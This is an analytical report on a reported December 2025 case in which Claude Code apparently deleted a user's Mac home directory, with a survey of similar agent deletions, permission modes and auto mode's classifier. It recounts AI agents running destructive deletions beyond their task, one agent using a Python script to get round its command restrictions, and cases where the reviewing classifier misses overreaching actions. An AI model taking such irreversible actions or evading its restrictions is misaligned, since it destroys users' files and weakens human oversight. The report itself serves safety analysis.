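# The reported deletion of a Mac user's home directory by Claude Code in December 2025

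## What was reported, and what can be confirmed

In December 2025 a Mac user reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, had deleted the user's home directory while cleaning up an old software project. The story spread widely, but nearly all of it comes from one Reddit post. The usual explanation is that the user had switched off the tool's safety prompts, which is based on a remark that a commenter on another site quoted.

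Claude Code is a coding agent that Anthropic released in February 2025. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the program reads and edits files and runs commands on the user's computer to carry it out. It runs commands through the shell, a program that interprets them and starts other programs with the resulting arguments. One of those programs, rm, removes files. With the options -rf, it deletes folders and everything in them without asking for confirmation or moving them to the Trash. The home directory holds a user's documents, settings and credentials. On a Mac its path is /Users/name, which can be written as ~ in the shell.

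Because a wrong command can do lasting harm, Claude Code normally shows a permission prompt before it takes an action that the user has not approved in advance. The permission mode determines which actions can go ahead without a prompt. According to users writing in December 2025, an rm command needed approval in the ordinary mode at that time. A user could also set an allow rule, which approves every command that matches a pattern, such as every command that starts with rm. In planning mode, Claude Code was supposed to leave files unchanged. Bypass mode, which the user starts with the flag --dangerously-skip-permissions, skips the prompts. Willison called this "YOLO mode", after "you only live once", in *Living dangerously with Claude*, a talk he gave before the incident.

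Anthropic has since added auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user, according to the 2026 version of its *permission modes* documentation. Claude Code could not have been in auto mode during the reported deletion, because Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced it for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which came out later.

### The post and how it spread

The fullest retelling comes from Docker, a company whose software isolates programs from the rest of a computer, and which used the case in 2026 to advertise a product for isolating coding agents. By its account, a user with the handle u/LovesWorkin posted on r/ClaudeAI, a Reddit forum about Anthropic's models, on 8 December 2025. The title was "Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac." (The CLI, or command-line interface, is the version of Claude Code that runs in a terminal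 window.) The user had asked Claude Code to clean up packages, that is, bundles of code, in an old repository, the folder in which a programmer keeps a project. Claude Code then ran this:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first three items are folders of the sort one finds in a software project. The fourth is the home directory.

Willison quoted the story on his blog the next day. According to Docker, he also shared it on X, and the Reddit post received more than 1,500 upvotes within hours. Around 14 December, the user tamnd submitted the story to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, under the title *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*. The submission had 240 points after a day. The Japanese news site Gigazine covered the story on 16 December.

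All of these lead back to the same Reddit thread, so having several of them doesn't strengthen the evidence. A search found no coverage by an established news organisation and no entry for the case in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. The catalogue's *Incident 1424* concerns a different reported deletion involving Claude Code, that of DataTalks.Club's production systems and database.

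### How good the evidence is

There is no reasonable doubt that the post existed. Willison quoted from the story, and the Hacker News submission linked to the post. Some commenters there had read the Reddit discussion.

The command is the next best-supported detail, but the evidence for it is secondhand. On 9 December, Willison (2025) published a passage credited to Claude, Anthropic's language model, in which Claude goes through a log supplied by the user and identifies the line ending in ~/. Language models can easily copy a line from a log, so a misquotation seems unlikely, but nobody has shown the log itself. Willison's post includes only Claude's reading of it. Docker promises "screenshotted command logs" for its series of articles as a whole, but for this case it prints only the command.

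The same passage contains a judgement about the cause, which deserves less trust. Claude wrote that "the Claude Code instance accidentally included" the home directory in the deletion. A log can show which command ran but not why the model wrote it, so "accidentally" is Claude's interpretation. The phrase "the Claude Code instance" suggests that a separate session of Claude wrote the explanation afterwards. That would fit Docker's claim that Claude Code on the damaged machine could no longer log in because its credentials had disappeared with everything else. If so, Claude was working from the log and had no inside knowledge of the first session.

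The user's own account is the only evidence of the damage. No forensic examination of the disk has come to light, nor has any later account by the user beyond comments in the original thread. "Wiped my whole mac" is too strong if the command was the one quoted, because it targeted the home directory and macOS itself is stored elsewhere. Willison wrote "most of a user's Mac" in his caption. The losses Docker lists are the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, the Library folder, where applications keep their data, and the Keychain, which stores passwords. A Mac keeps all of these in the home directory, so the list is consistent with the command. Docker may have taken it from the post or worked it out.

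Other details in Docker's article look like embellishment. Without citing a source, it quotes the user's request, mentions lost family photos, and describes a failed recovery attempt. The quoted request asks for the removal of test files, patches and plan documents, but Docker's own summary says the user wanted packages cleaned up. The request reads as though someone wrote it based on the folder names in the command. Docker also gives the full path of the home directory, which it seems to have built from a misspelled version of the Reddit handle. I would not be surprised if some of these details were true, but none has independent support.

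 Whether the user had a backup, or ever got the files back, is unknown.

A search found no statement on this case from Anthropic or its staff, who might know more than the user did, and nobody in the Hacker News thread writes as an employee. Docker reports that the developer Mike Wolak filed a report of an earlier deletion on Claude Code's public issue tracker in October 2025, and that Anthropic labelled it a bug and a security matter. Anthropic's 2026 documentation describes a prompt that appears before the home directory is removed, even in bypass mode, but no source connects that later safeguard with this user's loss.

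### Doubts that it happened

Several people on Hacker News thought the story might be invented. A commenter called bamboozled saw "not much evidence at all" for it, and another, resonious, said such a post is an easy way to get attention on Reddit. JumpCrisscross found it implausible that someone who could run a coding agent and understand its logs would have neither made backups nor isolated the agent from the rest of the machine. Another commenter, strangescript, reported using Claude Code on a Mac for more than 60 hours a week, always with permission prompts off, and said nothing remotely similar had happened.

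The last two arguments are weak. Competent people sometimes neglect their backups. Another commenter, farhanhubble, recalled a former boss, a principal data scientist with little faith in backups, who had wiped a work laptop. And one heavy user could have a clean record even if the failure does occur, as long as it is rare across a very large number of users. Others in the thread described similar but smaller incidents. ehnto had lost a configuration folder in the home directory that Claude Code had no reason to touch, and another commenter counted at least ten similar stories on Hacker News alone. Those stories make the report believable but don't confirm it, so the complaint about missing evidence still stands.

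The commenter throwaway314155 was suspicious because the user, in replies on Reddit, never seemed to acknowledge that --dangerously-skip-permissions existed. In frontpage's copy of the thread, maxbond responded with a line attributed to the user's Reddit comments: "This is the first time I've had any issues with yolo mode". The rest of the line said the user had worked that way for as long as coding tools had offered it. Throwaway314155 conceded the point, though maxbond added that this didn't show the story was real.

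### How the command could have got past the user

That quotation is the best evidence that Claude Code was in bypass mode, because it comes from the user and, on its natural reading, means that the prompts were off during this session. Many people had settled on this explanation anyway, and one commenter, iLoveOncall, complained that everybody was blaming the user for "supposedly" using the flag. Their agreement is only weak evidence.

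The remark is second-hand, and its meaning depends on slang. Willison used "YOLO mode" for exactly this flag, and maxbond couldn't think of another meaning. But the paper *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) uses the term for letting any coding agent run unchecked, and mentions it alongside the habit of auto-approving everything. Someone with very broad standing approvals might also call that yolo mode. Bypass mode is therefore the most likely route, but the remark doesn't prove it.

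An allow rule for rm would also have let Claude Code run this command without asking, even if the user had not started it with the flag. Resonious was sure that the user had at some point clicked a button to allow any rm command, but offered no evidence. The developer Waylon Walker said only that anyone who had already approved rm was exposed.

It is also possible that a prompt appeared and the user approved it. Walker noted that the first half of the command looks fine and that the dangerous part is two characters at the end of the line.

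Finally, Claude Code's own checks may have failed, as they reportedly had in Wolak's earlier case. According to Docker, Wolak was not using the flag, but Claude Code still ran a deletion that started at the root of the file system and removed every file Wolak owned. Docker says the permission system had not detected what the command would expand to. On Hacker News, mjd described a less serious failure from a few months earlier, in which Claude Code, also without the flag, opened a file outside the folder it was supposed to stay in. Both reports concern other people's machines, and nothing from LovesWorkin points to a similar fault.

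A complete log of the session might settle the matter if it recorded the permission mode. The user's settings might also have helped, but Claude Code keeps them in the home directory, so the command would have deleted them too.

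## How the command reached the home directory

The command could do its damage with everything on the Mac working normally. The decisive step came when the shell prepared the list of things to delete, before rm started.

### From the typed line to the deletion

The shell first splits the line at the spaces into six words: rm, -rf, tests/, patches/, plan/ and ~/. The first is the program to start, the second holds two options, and the other four are targets. The shell then looks for characters with a special meaning. An unquoted ~ at the start of a word is one of them, and the shell replaces it with the path of the home directory. This step is tilde expansion. What rm receives is therefore:

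`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ /Users/name/`

The shell replaces the tilde with the full path of the home directory before rm runs. The first three targets are relative paths, which the operating system looks up in the folder where the command runs, presumably the old repository. The fourth, once expanded, begins with a slash, so it leads to the same place from any folder. Starting Claude Code inside a project therefore does not by itself confine a deletion to that project.

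Docker blames "a single trailing slash" for the loss, but the slash makes no difference here, and `rm -rf ~` would have done the same. Quotation marks do matter:

| Target as typed | What rm receives | What rm tries to delete |
|---|---|---|
| `~/` | `/Users/name/` | the home directory |
| `"~/"` | `~/` | a folder literally named ~ in the current folder |
| `./~` | `./~` | the same folder named ~ |
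| `"$HOME/"` | `/Users/name/` | the home directory, because double quotes don't stop the shell from filling in a variable |

If the last target had been in quotation marks, Claude Code's command would have removed the three project folders and probably finished without an error, because -f suppresses error messages about targets that don't exist.

The -r option extends the deletion to everything inside a folder, and -f turns off rm's confirmation prompts. Even without -f, rm rarely prompts for confirmation, and does so mainly for write-protected files. In *Becoming Homeless*, Hansen describes accidentally making a folder named ~ and typing `rm -r ~` to delete it. The first sign of trouble was a prompt about a write-protected file in .ssh, a folder for login keys. Hansen then listed the home directory, found it empty, and resolved to write ./~ next time.

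Finder, the Mac's file manager, moves unwanted files to the Trash folder, whereas rm removes their entries from the file system and frees the space. The Trash folder is inside the home directory, so this command also targeted anything the user had already put there. Recovering the freed data is difficult on a modern Mac. According to Docker, macOS uses a function called TRIM to notify the solid-state drive of blocks no longer in use, which the drive can then clear.

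### What "wiped my whole Mac" can mean

A copy of the Reddit post on another site, *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, includes more of Claude's explanation to the user. Claude deduced its list of what the command "would wipe out" from the path, not from an inventory of the damaged disk. Docker's list of losses closely matches Claude's, so Docker's list probably has no other basis.

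At the end of the log, Claude found the error "current working directory was deleted". Repositories are usually inside the home directory, and if this one was, deleting the fourth target would also have deleted the rest of the repository.

macOS itself was not a target, and it has strong protection anyway. It keeps its system files on a separate volume that is read-only in normal use, and System Integrity Protection (SIP) stops even an administrator from changing them. The Mac should still have been able to start, but without the user's documents, saved passwords and settings.

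Parts of the home directory may also have survived. A macOS system called TCC restricts which apps can open folders such as Desktop and Documents, and macOS also guards some of the data in the Library folder. *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command (‘rm -rf ~’) During Development Session*, a user's bug report about a rival coding tool, says that SIP and TCC blocked some of the deletions and that the data loss was partial. How much these protections would have saved in December depends on the access the Mac user had given the terminal app, which is unknown.

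rm has a safeguard of its own, but it is narrow. Under POSIX, the standard for Unix commands, rm must reject the root folder, written /, which contains every other folder on the system. It must also reject the current folder and its parent when the user writes them as . and .. respectively. A home directory is none of these when the command gives its full path. To rm, /Users/name is a folder like any other, and an administrator clearing out an old account might have good reason to delete it.

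The Linux version of rm has an option, --no-preserve-root, that turns off the root check. Aleksandersen (2016), in *rm -rf / in Windows Subsystem for Linux*, used it when trying to delete a whole Windows drive from WSL, the Windows feature that runs Linux programs. The check would not have protected the drive anyway, because the drive appeared at /mnt/c rather than /.

### Why the model wrote ~/

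Nobody has established why the model put the home directory in a list of project folders. Every explanation so far is a guess.

Docker says it doesn't know why the command included the home directory, but offers three possible explanations. The model may have taken "clean up" to include the home directory, used ~/ as if it were a harmless separator, or imitated shell snippets in its training data. None of these explanations can be tested from the command alone.

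In the Hacker News thread that tamnd started, winrid thought Claude Code forgets which folder it is in. Another commenter had seen this happen, though rarely. This explains the command poorly because ~/ means the same folder whichever folder Claude Code is in. Forgetting the current folder would be more likely to cause a mistake with a relative path such as tests/. A third commenter, arthurcolle, suspected "emergent misalignment", meaning harmful tendencies that a model develops without anyone intending them. Their evidence was strange behaviour by an older model, Claude 3 Opus, in a terminal experiment, which has little bearing on one extra item in a deletion command.

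Another guess is that the repository contained a folder literally named ~, and the model copied all four targets from a directory listing, overlooking that the shell would read the last one as the home directory. All four end in a slash, as folders do in some listings. A report ten days before the Reddit post described Claude Code creating a folder named ~ on another user's computer. The post doesn't mention such a folder, but if the user's log includes a listing of the repository from before the deletion, it could show whether one existed.

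### Commands that look local

Whatever the model's reason, the failure can be defined as running a command whose text appears to target something inside the folder where the agent is supposed to be working, but whose real target is outside it. The real target is whatever the command reaches after the shell has expanded symbols and variables and the software has followed any links.

The December command fits this definition only loosely. ~ is standard notation, and a programmer who reads the command carefully can tell what it refers to. But it looks like another project folder because it follows three of them and, like them, ends in a slash. According to zahlman on Hacker News, many people in the Reddit thread, including some who were mocking the user, seemed to think that rm can delete only what is inside the current folder, or perhaps didn't know that ~ expands to an absolute path.

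Some other reported deletions by Claude Code fit better, and others don't fit at all. In most of them, the permission mode is as uncertain as in the December case.

Issue 12637 on Claude Code's public issue tracker, which JeffreyUrban filed in November 2025, is the clearest fit. Claude Code had mistakenly created a folder literally named ~, and it deleted the home directory when later trying to remove that folder. The retellings disagree about the command. Docker gives it as an unquoted `rm -rf ~`, while *Claude Code dangerously-skip-permissions*, a developer's guide to bypass mode, gives it as `rm -rf *`, where * stands for the contents of the current folder. Docker's version is more plausible, because a shell expands ~ before it expands * and does not expand the result again. With `rm -rf *`, rm would have received ~ as an ordinary name and deleted the stray folder and the items beside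 it, but not the home directory. Docker's command would also have looked correct to anyone who had just seen a folder called ~ in a listing. Neither retelling gives the permission mode or lists what was lost, though the guide quotes JeffreyUrban as finding the recovery "super frustrating".

Links between folders can have the same effect without any special character in the command. In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered a since-deleted Reddit post in which a developer said Claude Code had removed 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. *When an AI agent gets filesystem access*, an opinion piece by claudenews (2026), attributes the loss to junctions, Windows links that make a folder stored in one place appear in another. On that account, the agent was deleting a test environment and followed the junctions into live data. This would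 fit the definition well, since paths inside the test environment led to files outside it, but the evidence is weak.

The page for cc-safe-setup, a tool that blocks dangerous commands, lists a similar case, issue 36339, in which a junction inside a project led to the user's directory and Claude Code deleted everything there. Whether a link is dangerous depends on the program doing the deleting. Georges (2021) traced the system calls of the Linux version of rm and found that it does not follow symbolic links, the Unix counterpart of junctions, when it goes through a folder's contents. It is unclear which program deleted the files in September.

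According to The CyberSec Guru, a quoting error caused another loss (issue 82165), after a user in Bengaluru asked Claude Code to clear an application cache in WSL. If the misplaced quotation marks changed the command's target, this case fits the same pattern.

The 700 GB home directory that Claude deleted in August 2026 is harder to classify, because there are two versions of what happened. In *Bad news*, Guillemot (2026) describes asking Fable, one of Anthropic's models, for a way to clear out /tmp, the folder for temporary files, which coding agents had been filling with junk. While Fable was having its design reviewed, Anthropic's safety classifier moved the work to Opus 5 and then to the older Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 pointed out that a deletion could follow a link in /tmp to data stored elsewhere, so it wrote a "safe" script meant to delete only inside /tmp. To prove that the script worked,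 Opus 4.8 tried to delete the home directory, and the script didn't stop it. In this version the case does not fit, because the test targeted the home directory on purpose and the safeguard was faulty.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* instead blames a "fatal variable collision" in its headline. A Ukrainian retelling, 24 Канал's *Штучний інтелект Claude випадково знищив 700 гігабайтів даних на ПК розробника* (2026), explains that the test correctly marked the home directory as a dangerous target, but the cleanup step then used the same variable and deleted the directory. That version fits the definition, because a line such as `rm -rf "$target"` looks like routine tidying to anyone who doesn't know the variable's current value. Guillemot's thread deserves more weight because it is the original report, but it is so brief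 that it may leave out the cleanup step. Guillemot later recovered some of the files from GitHub and from fragments on the disk.

Wolak's case from October 2025 (issue 10077), in which the prompts were reportedly on, is impossible to classify. Wolak was working on a firmware project in Ubuntu Linux under WSL. The deletion started at the root and produced thousands of "Permission denied" messages for system folders, which survived because Wolak's account didn't own them. According to the guide to bypass mode, the log contains these messages but not the command itself, so Docker's claim that Claude Code failed to detect a destructive expansion must be an inference.

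The command probably wasn't a plain `rm -rf /`, which rm on Ubuntu rejects. `rm -rf /*` gets past that check because the shell replaces `/*` with a list of the folders inside the root. So does `rm -rf "$folder"/*` if the variable is empty, though this command looks as if it would delete only the contents of one folder.

The deletion by Opus 5 in August 2026 involved a different error. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, a Reddit user had asked for a backup on a Windows computer. The model ran `rm -rf "/c/Users/harih/"` to remove what it had identified as a misplaced backup, but the path was the user's profile directory, the Windows equivalent of a home directory. The user wrote that the entire drive was gone, but KOCPC points out that the screenshots show only the deletion of that folder. Tom's Hardware suggests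 that the model was expecting a Windows-style path, C:\Users\, and mistook the Unix-style path for a temporary backup. The command already contained the full path, in quotation marks, and the error was about what the folder contained. Showing the user the expanded path before running the command would have revealed the target in December, but it would have added nothing here.

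## Would approval of each command have prevented it?

Many of the people who discussed the case in December 2025 blamed the user. Few of them spelled out the reasoning, but it runs roughly like this:

1. The user had turned off Claude Code's permission prompts.
2. With the prompts on, Claude Code would have asked before running the command.
3. The user would have read the command and refused it.

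One view is that the user lost the files by choosing to turn off the approval prompts. In the Hacker News thread that tamnd started, a commenter called blitz_skull wrote that Claude Code can't run rm unless the user has approved it, and concluded, "So, it's entirely the user's fault here."

The claim that the prompts were off is based on the second-hand remark about "yolo mode" and is probably true. The other two claims are about what would have happened if they had been on, and there is now much more evidence about that than there was in December.

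### Whether a prompt would have appeared

In its ordinary mode, Claude Code should have asked for approval before running the command, unless the user had an allow rule for `rm` or Claude Code's checks failed, as they reportedly did in Wolak's case.

Many users give standing approval to shell commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. Anthropic also found that 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. These figures come from six months after the incident and don't show how many rules covered rm. Still, a user who had never used bypass mode could easily have approved the command in advance.

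Many of the rules cover a whole programming language, such as Python, and Anthropic regards such a rule as almost the same as allowing everything. On Hacker News, hurturue gave a one-line Python command for deleting a settings file without rm. It would fail as typed, because Python doesn't expand the ~ in it, but would work with the full path. Another commenter, furyofantares, had seen Claude Code run a Python script to do something its restrictions had stopped it from doing directly.

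Blitz_skull could fairly reply that an allow rule is also the user's choice, but that is a weaker criticism of the user. Someone who clicks "don't ask again" while clearing out a build folder has not really agreed to lose their home directory. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) advise designers of permission systems not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue.

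### Whether the user would have refused

A deletion would probably have got more attention than most requests. Resonious reported "a shot of adrenaline" whenever Claude Code asked to run rm. Orliesaurus never lets an agent delete anything, and instead reads the command and runs it by hand. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 software practitioners answered the permission questions. Of these, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, 69.2% said they were less likely to allow deletion, and 23.4% said they would never allow it.

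But these are people's descriptions of their own habits, and in the same survey only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully. About a third said they skim them, a fifth approve by default, and a third have become less careful over time.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was nearly as high, at 61%, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet or connected tools, with destructive or privileged commands in between. Of the developers who knew of an incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. That gap remained after Wu and colleagues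 adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to account for because heavy users may hear more stories and see more prompts.

The circumstances in December would have made a careless approval more likely. In Salerno and colleagues, 63.6% of respondents said that people look harder at requests they don't expect. This user had asked for a clean-up, so a prompt to approve rm would not have surprised them, and the first three folders looked like things to clean up. Walker thought the first half of the command looked fine but still found the danger "pretty obvious" after reading it all, according to the post *A quote from Claude*.

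Reading the whole command might not have been enough, since some people on Reddit didn't seem to know that ~/ could refer to a folder outside the project. A prompt shows the command but leaves the user to work out what it would delete. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of file damage and related flaws. It counts 31 in which an uninformative prompt played a part and 80 in which the user had let actions run automatically. Because these are all reports of things going wrong, the counts can't show how many losses prompts prevented.

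### The dispute over approving commands

Hacker News commenters argued less about this user than about whether anyone can work with the approval prompts on. Goodrubyist approved every command and still found the agent much faster than doing the work by hand. Stevefan1999 let read-only commands run automatically but required approval for anything that could change a file. Another commenter, impulser_, recommended that users "read and confirm what it does".

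Forrestthewoods called AI tools "honestly unusable" without yolo mode because a question arrived every 3 to 15 seconds, and said one every 5 or 15 minutes would have been tolerable. Frostiness argued that anyone who approves nearly everything individually is "not much faster than just doing it yourself".

Other users, including strangescript with the 60-hour weeks, had used bypass mode heavily and lost nothing. Mordymoop couldn't recall Claude Code ever deleting a file it should have kept. Nurettin had skipped permissions for months without trouble, and suggested this was because they avoided bulk file operations and stuck to code changes. Pcwelder thought the mode could be worth the risk, but also singled out clean-up tasks as ones to watch and be ready to interrupt.

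These reports are probably honest, but clean records like strangescript's can't show that the failure is rare enough to ignore. Even a user who has lost nothing in 1,000 independent sessions can be fairly confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000.

Both camps were describing the same problem, which is that people turn off prompts or stop reading them when they come often enough to be a nuisance. Users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which appeared around that mode's launch in March 2026. By August Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a careful user would also approve most of them. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action, so they evidently do push back when the question seems worth their time.

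### A test with 1,053 people

To find out how often people catch a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no harm.

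The testers refused 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode's reviewing model, the classifier, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people refused 6 that auto mode allowed. Those four figures are enough to fill in the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
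| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The figures are consistent, since 143 minus 6 and 937 minus 800 both give 137. A system that stopped a command whenever either the tester or auto mode objected would have caught 943, or 89.6%. Adding the testers' judgement to auto mode's would therefore have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point.

The human testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Claude Code users reject 3% of all prompts, almost the same rate, which suggests that by then the testers could hardly tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. The comparison is rough because the testers and the users are different groups.

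The study has limits. A vendor working for Anthropic ran it, and Anthropic published the results when it announced auto mode as the default. The testers weren't risking their own files, and people who could lose their home directory would presumably be more careful. On the other hand, the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic's post doesn't list the dangerous commands, so it's unclear how many resembled the one in December. It also doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode rejected harmless commands in the same sessions, which matters because a reviewer that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

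Anthropic also looked at real sessions, where people had something to lose. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade them for harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Harm as serious as deleting rows from a live database appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, perhaps according to how risky the work was, and the percentages for flagged sessions are a poor measure of the risk in an ordinary one.

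### Why players of a game did better

Players of a browser game missed far fewer threats than Anthropic's testers, who missed 86.4%. The players approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. In scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, the game's creator analyses more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions and finds that players missed about a third of the threats on average.

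Most of the gap probably comes from how often threats appeared. About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and the game warned players about them. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many routine ones and had no reason to expect it. Players also lost points for approving a threat, while testers who approved the dangerous command could simply continue working. Players did far better even though the game's time pressure should have made them worse.

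Players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as `rm -rf /`, but 35.0% of attempts to read things outside the task, such as a file of cloud credentials. The low miss rate for destructive commands is the best evidence that an alert person would have stopped the command in December, but players also blocked `rm -rf dist/`, a routine removal of build output, 45% of the time, which weakens this evidence. Many were apparently reacting to `rm -rf` itself. Someone who did that at work would keep blocking legitimate clean-ups and would probably learn to let them through.

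A prompt would therefore have given this user a real chance to save the files, but nobody can know whether it would have worked. The chance may have been well above 13.6% for an attentive user early in a session, but it could have been very small after an hour of clicking through prompts.

### What the warnings add

A better argument for blaming the user is that anyone who uses the flag on a computer full of irreplaceable files takes a known risk. This holds regardless of how the user would have responded to a prompt. The flag has "dangerously" in its name. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation now tells people to use bypass mode only in isolated environments, such as containers, where Claude Code can't damage the rest of the machine. The first time someone starts an interactive session with the mode enabled, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for what happens without permission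 checks.

If the "yolo mode" remark is accurate, that criticism seems fair. But it is a criticism of running the agent where it could reach those files, and approving each command would not have changed that. Maxbond similarly wrote on Hacker News that the flag was the proximal cause, not the root cause.

It is debatable whether Anthropic should have done more than warn users. Turnsout thought the company should allow the flag only inside a container. Maxbond questioned how far it should go to protect people who are "literally telling us to let them shoot their foot", and preferred making the safe option easier to use. Anthropic's own figures are a reason to do more than warn, because a quarter of sessions start in a mode meant for isolated environments, and it is hard to believe that all of those users are working in one.

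### Auto mode

In the December thread, upbeat_general wished for "a light supervisor model" that would stop very dangerous commands and allow everything else. Anthropic announced something close to that on 24 March 2026.

In auto mode, Claude Code lets most file reads and edits inside the project go ahead without review. Shell commands and other actions with more potential for harm generally go to the classifier. In the launch version, as Anthropic described it, the classifier sees the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions. Claude Code removes Claude's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the output of earlier commands, which might contain an attacker's instructions. Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules because they would let commands skip the review.

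The classifier first runs a quick yes-or-no check that errs on the side of blocking, then uses step-by-step reasoning to review anything the check flags. At launch, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. The review cut that to 0.4% but let through more of the dangerous actions. When the classifier blocks something, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user gets prompts again.

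By default, the classifier blocks actions such as irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, deploying to production, and sending sensitive data to outside services. The launch rules that Willison reproduced allowed ordinary deletions inside the project but treated "wandering into ~/" as going beyond the task. The December command breaks those rules as written. In the current version, a separate check normally handles an rm command aimed at the home directory before it reaches the classifier.

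Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted, and it missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up" makes that error more likely, because it authorises some deletion without saying how much.

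Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, ran an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped. They attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the harder workload and don't see a contradiction. The results vary enormously with what the testers put in front of it:

| Test of auto mode | What it had to stop | Missed |
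|---|---|---:|
| Anthropic, around launch | 52 real actions beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Anthropic, around launch | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | Unauthorised actions in ambiguous tasks | 81.0% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% |

None of these figures measures the chance that auto mode would miss a mistaken deletion on an ordinary user's computer. The 17% probably comes closest, since the actions were real and Claude was trying to help.

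Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans from 14 August 2026. It later extended the default to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, starting with version 2.1.283. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default for Pro, Max and Team users in most of its other Claude apps the following week.

The main objection is that auto mode leaves one AI model to judge another. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, so it may share blind spots with the model it reviews. Willison objected on launch day that AI-based protections are "non-deterministic by nature", meaning they may not give the same answer every time. He was writing mainly about attacks through malicious instructions, but the point also applies to accidents. By August, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison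 (2026) accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He also pointed to the 11% that it missed, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks.

Referring doubtful actions to a person doesn't solve the problem, because the person can still approve them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. An automated reviewer allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Salerno and colleagues, describing what appears to be the same study, report that people explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the task.

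Anthropic says auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and it recommends human review for high-stakes systems. That advice makes sense for people who read each command, but many users who think they do are probably no longer doing so by the fiftieth prompt.

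## Limits that do not depend on anyone's judgment

Auto mode still relies on a model's judgment, but other safeguards are mechanical. Some are rules that block dangerous commands before they start, though they can miss a deletion written in an unfamiliar form. Others are boundaries, which let a command start but limit the files it can reach, however it is written. Boundaries can't protect the files that the agent needs for its work.

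Claude Code has a built-in rule that protects critical paths, which are folders such as the home directory, from rm and rmdir (a command for removing empty folders). Users can add deny rules, which forbid every command that matches a pattern, and hooks, which are scripts that Claude Code runs at set moments, such as before each command. Claude Code also has a sandbox, whose boundary the operating system enforces. Users can also run the whole agent in a container or a virtual machine, or give it its own user account.

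The table shows what each safeguard would do to the December command on its own, assuming that the repository was inside the home directory:

| Safeguard | What happens to the command | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Critical-path check, in its current form | Claude Code asks first or denies it | Everything, unless someone approves it |
| Deny rule or hook against rm | Claude Code refuses it | Everything |
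| Sandbox, with no retries outside it | rm runs but can delete only inside the project | The home directory, apart from the repository |
| Separate user account | `~/` means the agent's own home directory | The user's home directory, apart from the three project folders |
| Container or virtual machine | `~/` means a home directory inside it | The user's home directory, apart from some or all of the project |
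| Backup | The deletion goes ahead | Whatever the last backup contains |

### The check on critical paths

According to Anthropic, the critical paths include the root folder and the folders directly inside it, the home directory, and the folder where Claude Code is working, along with every folder above it. Claude Code treats recursive deletions on an external drive the same way. It also checks nested commands, and it flags deletions such as `rm -rf "$folder"/*` because the variable might be empty.

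An allow rule can't approve the removal of a critical path. Otherwise, a standing approval for rm would cover the home directory too.

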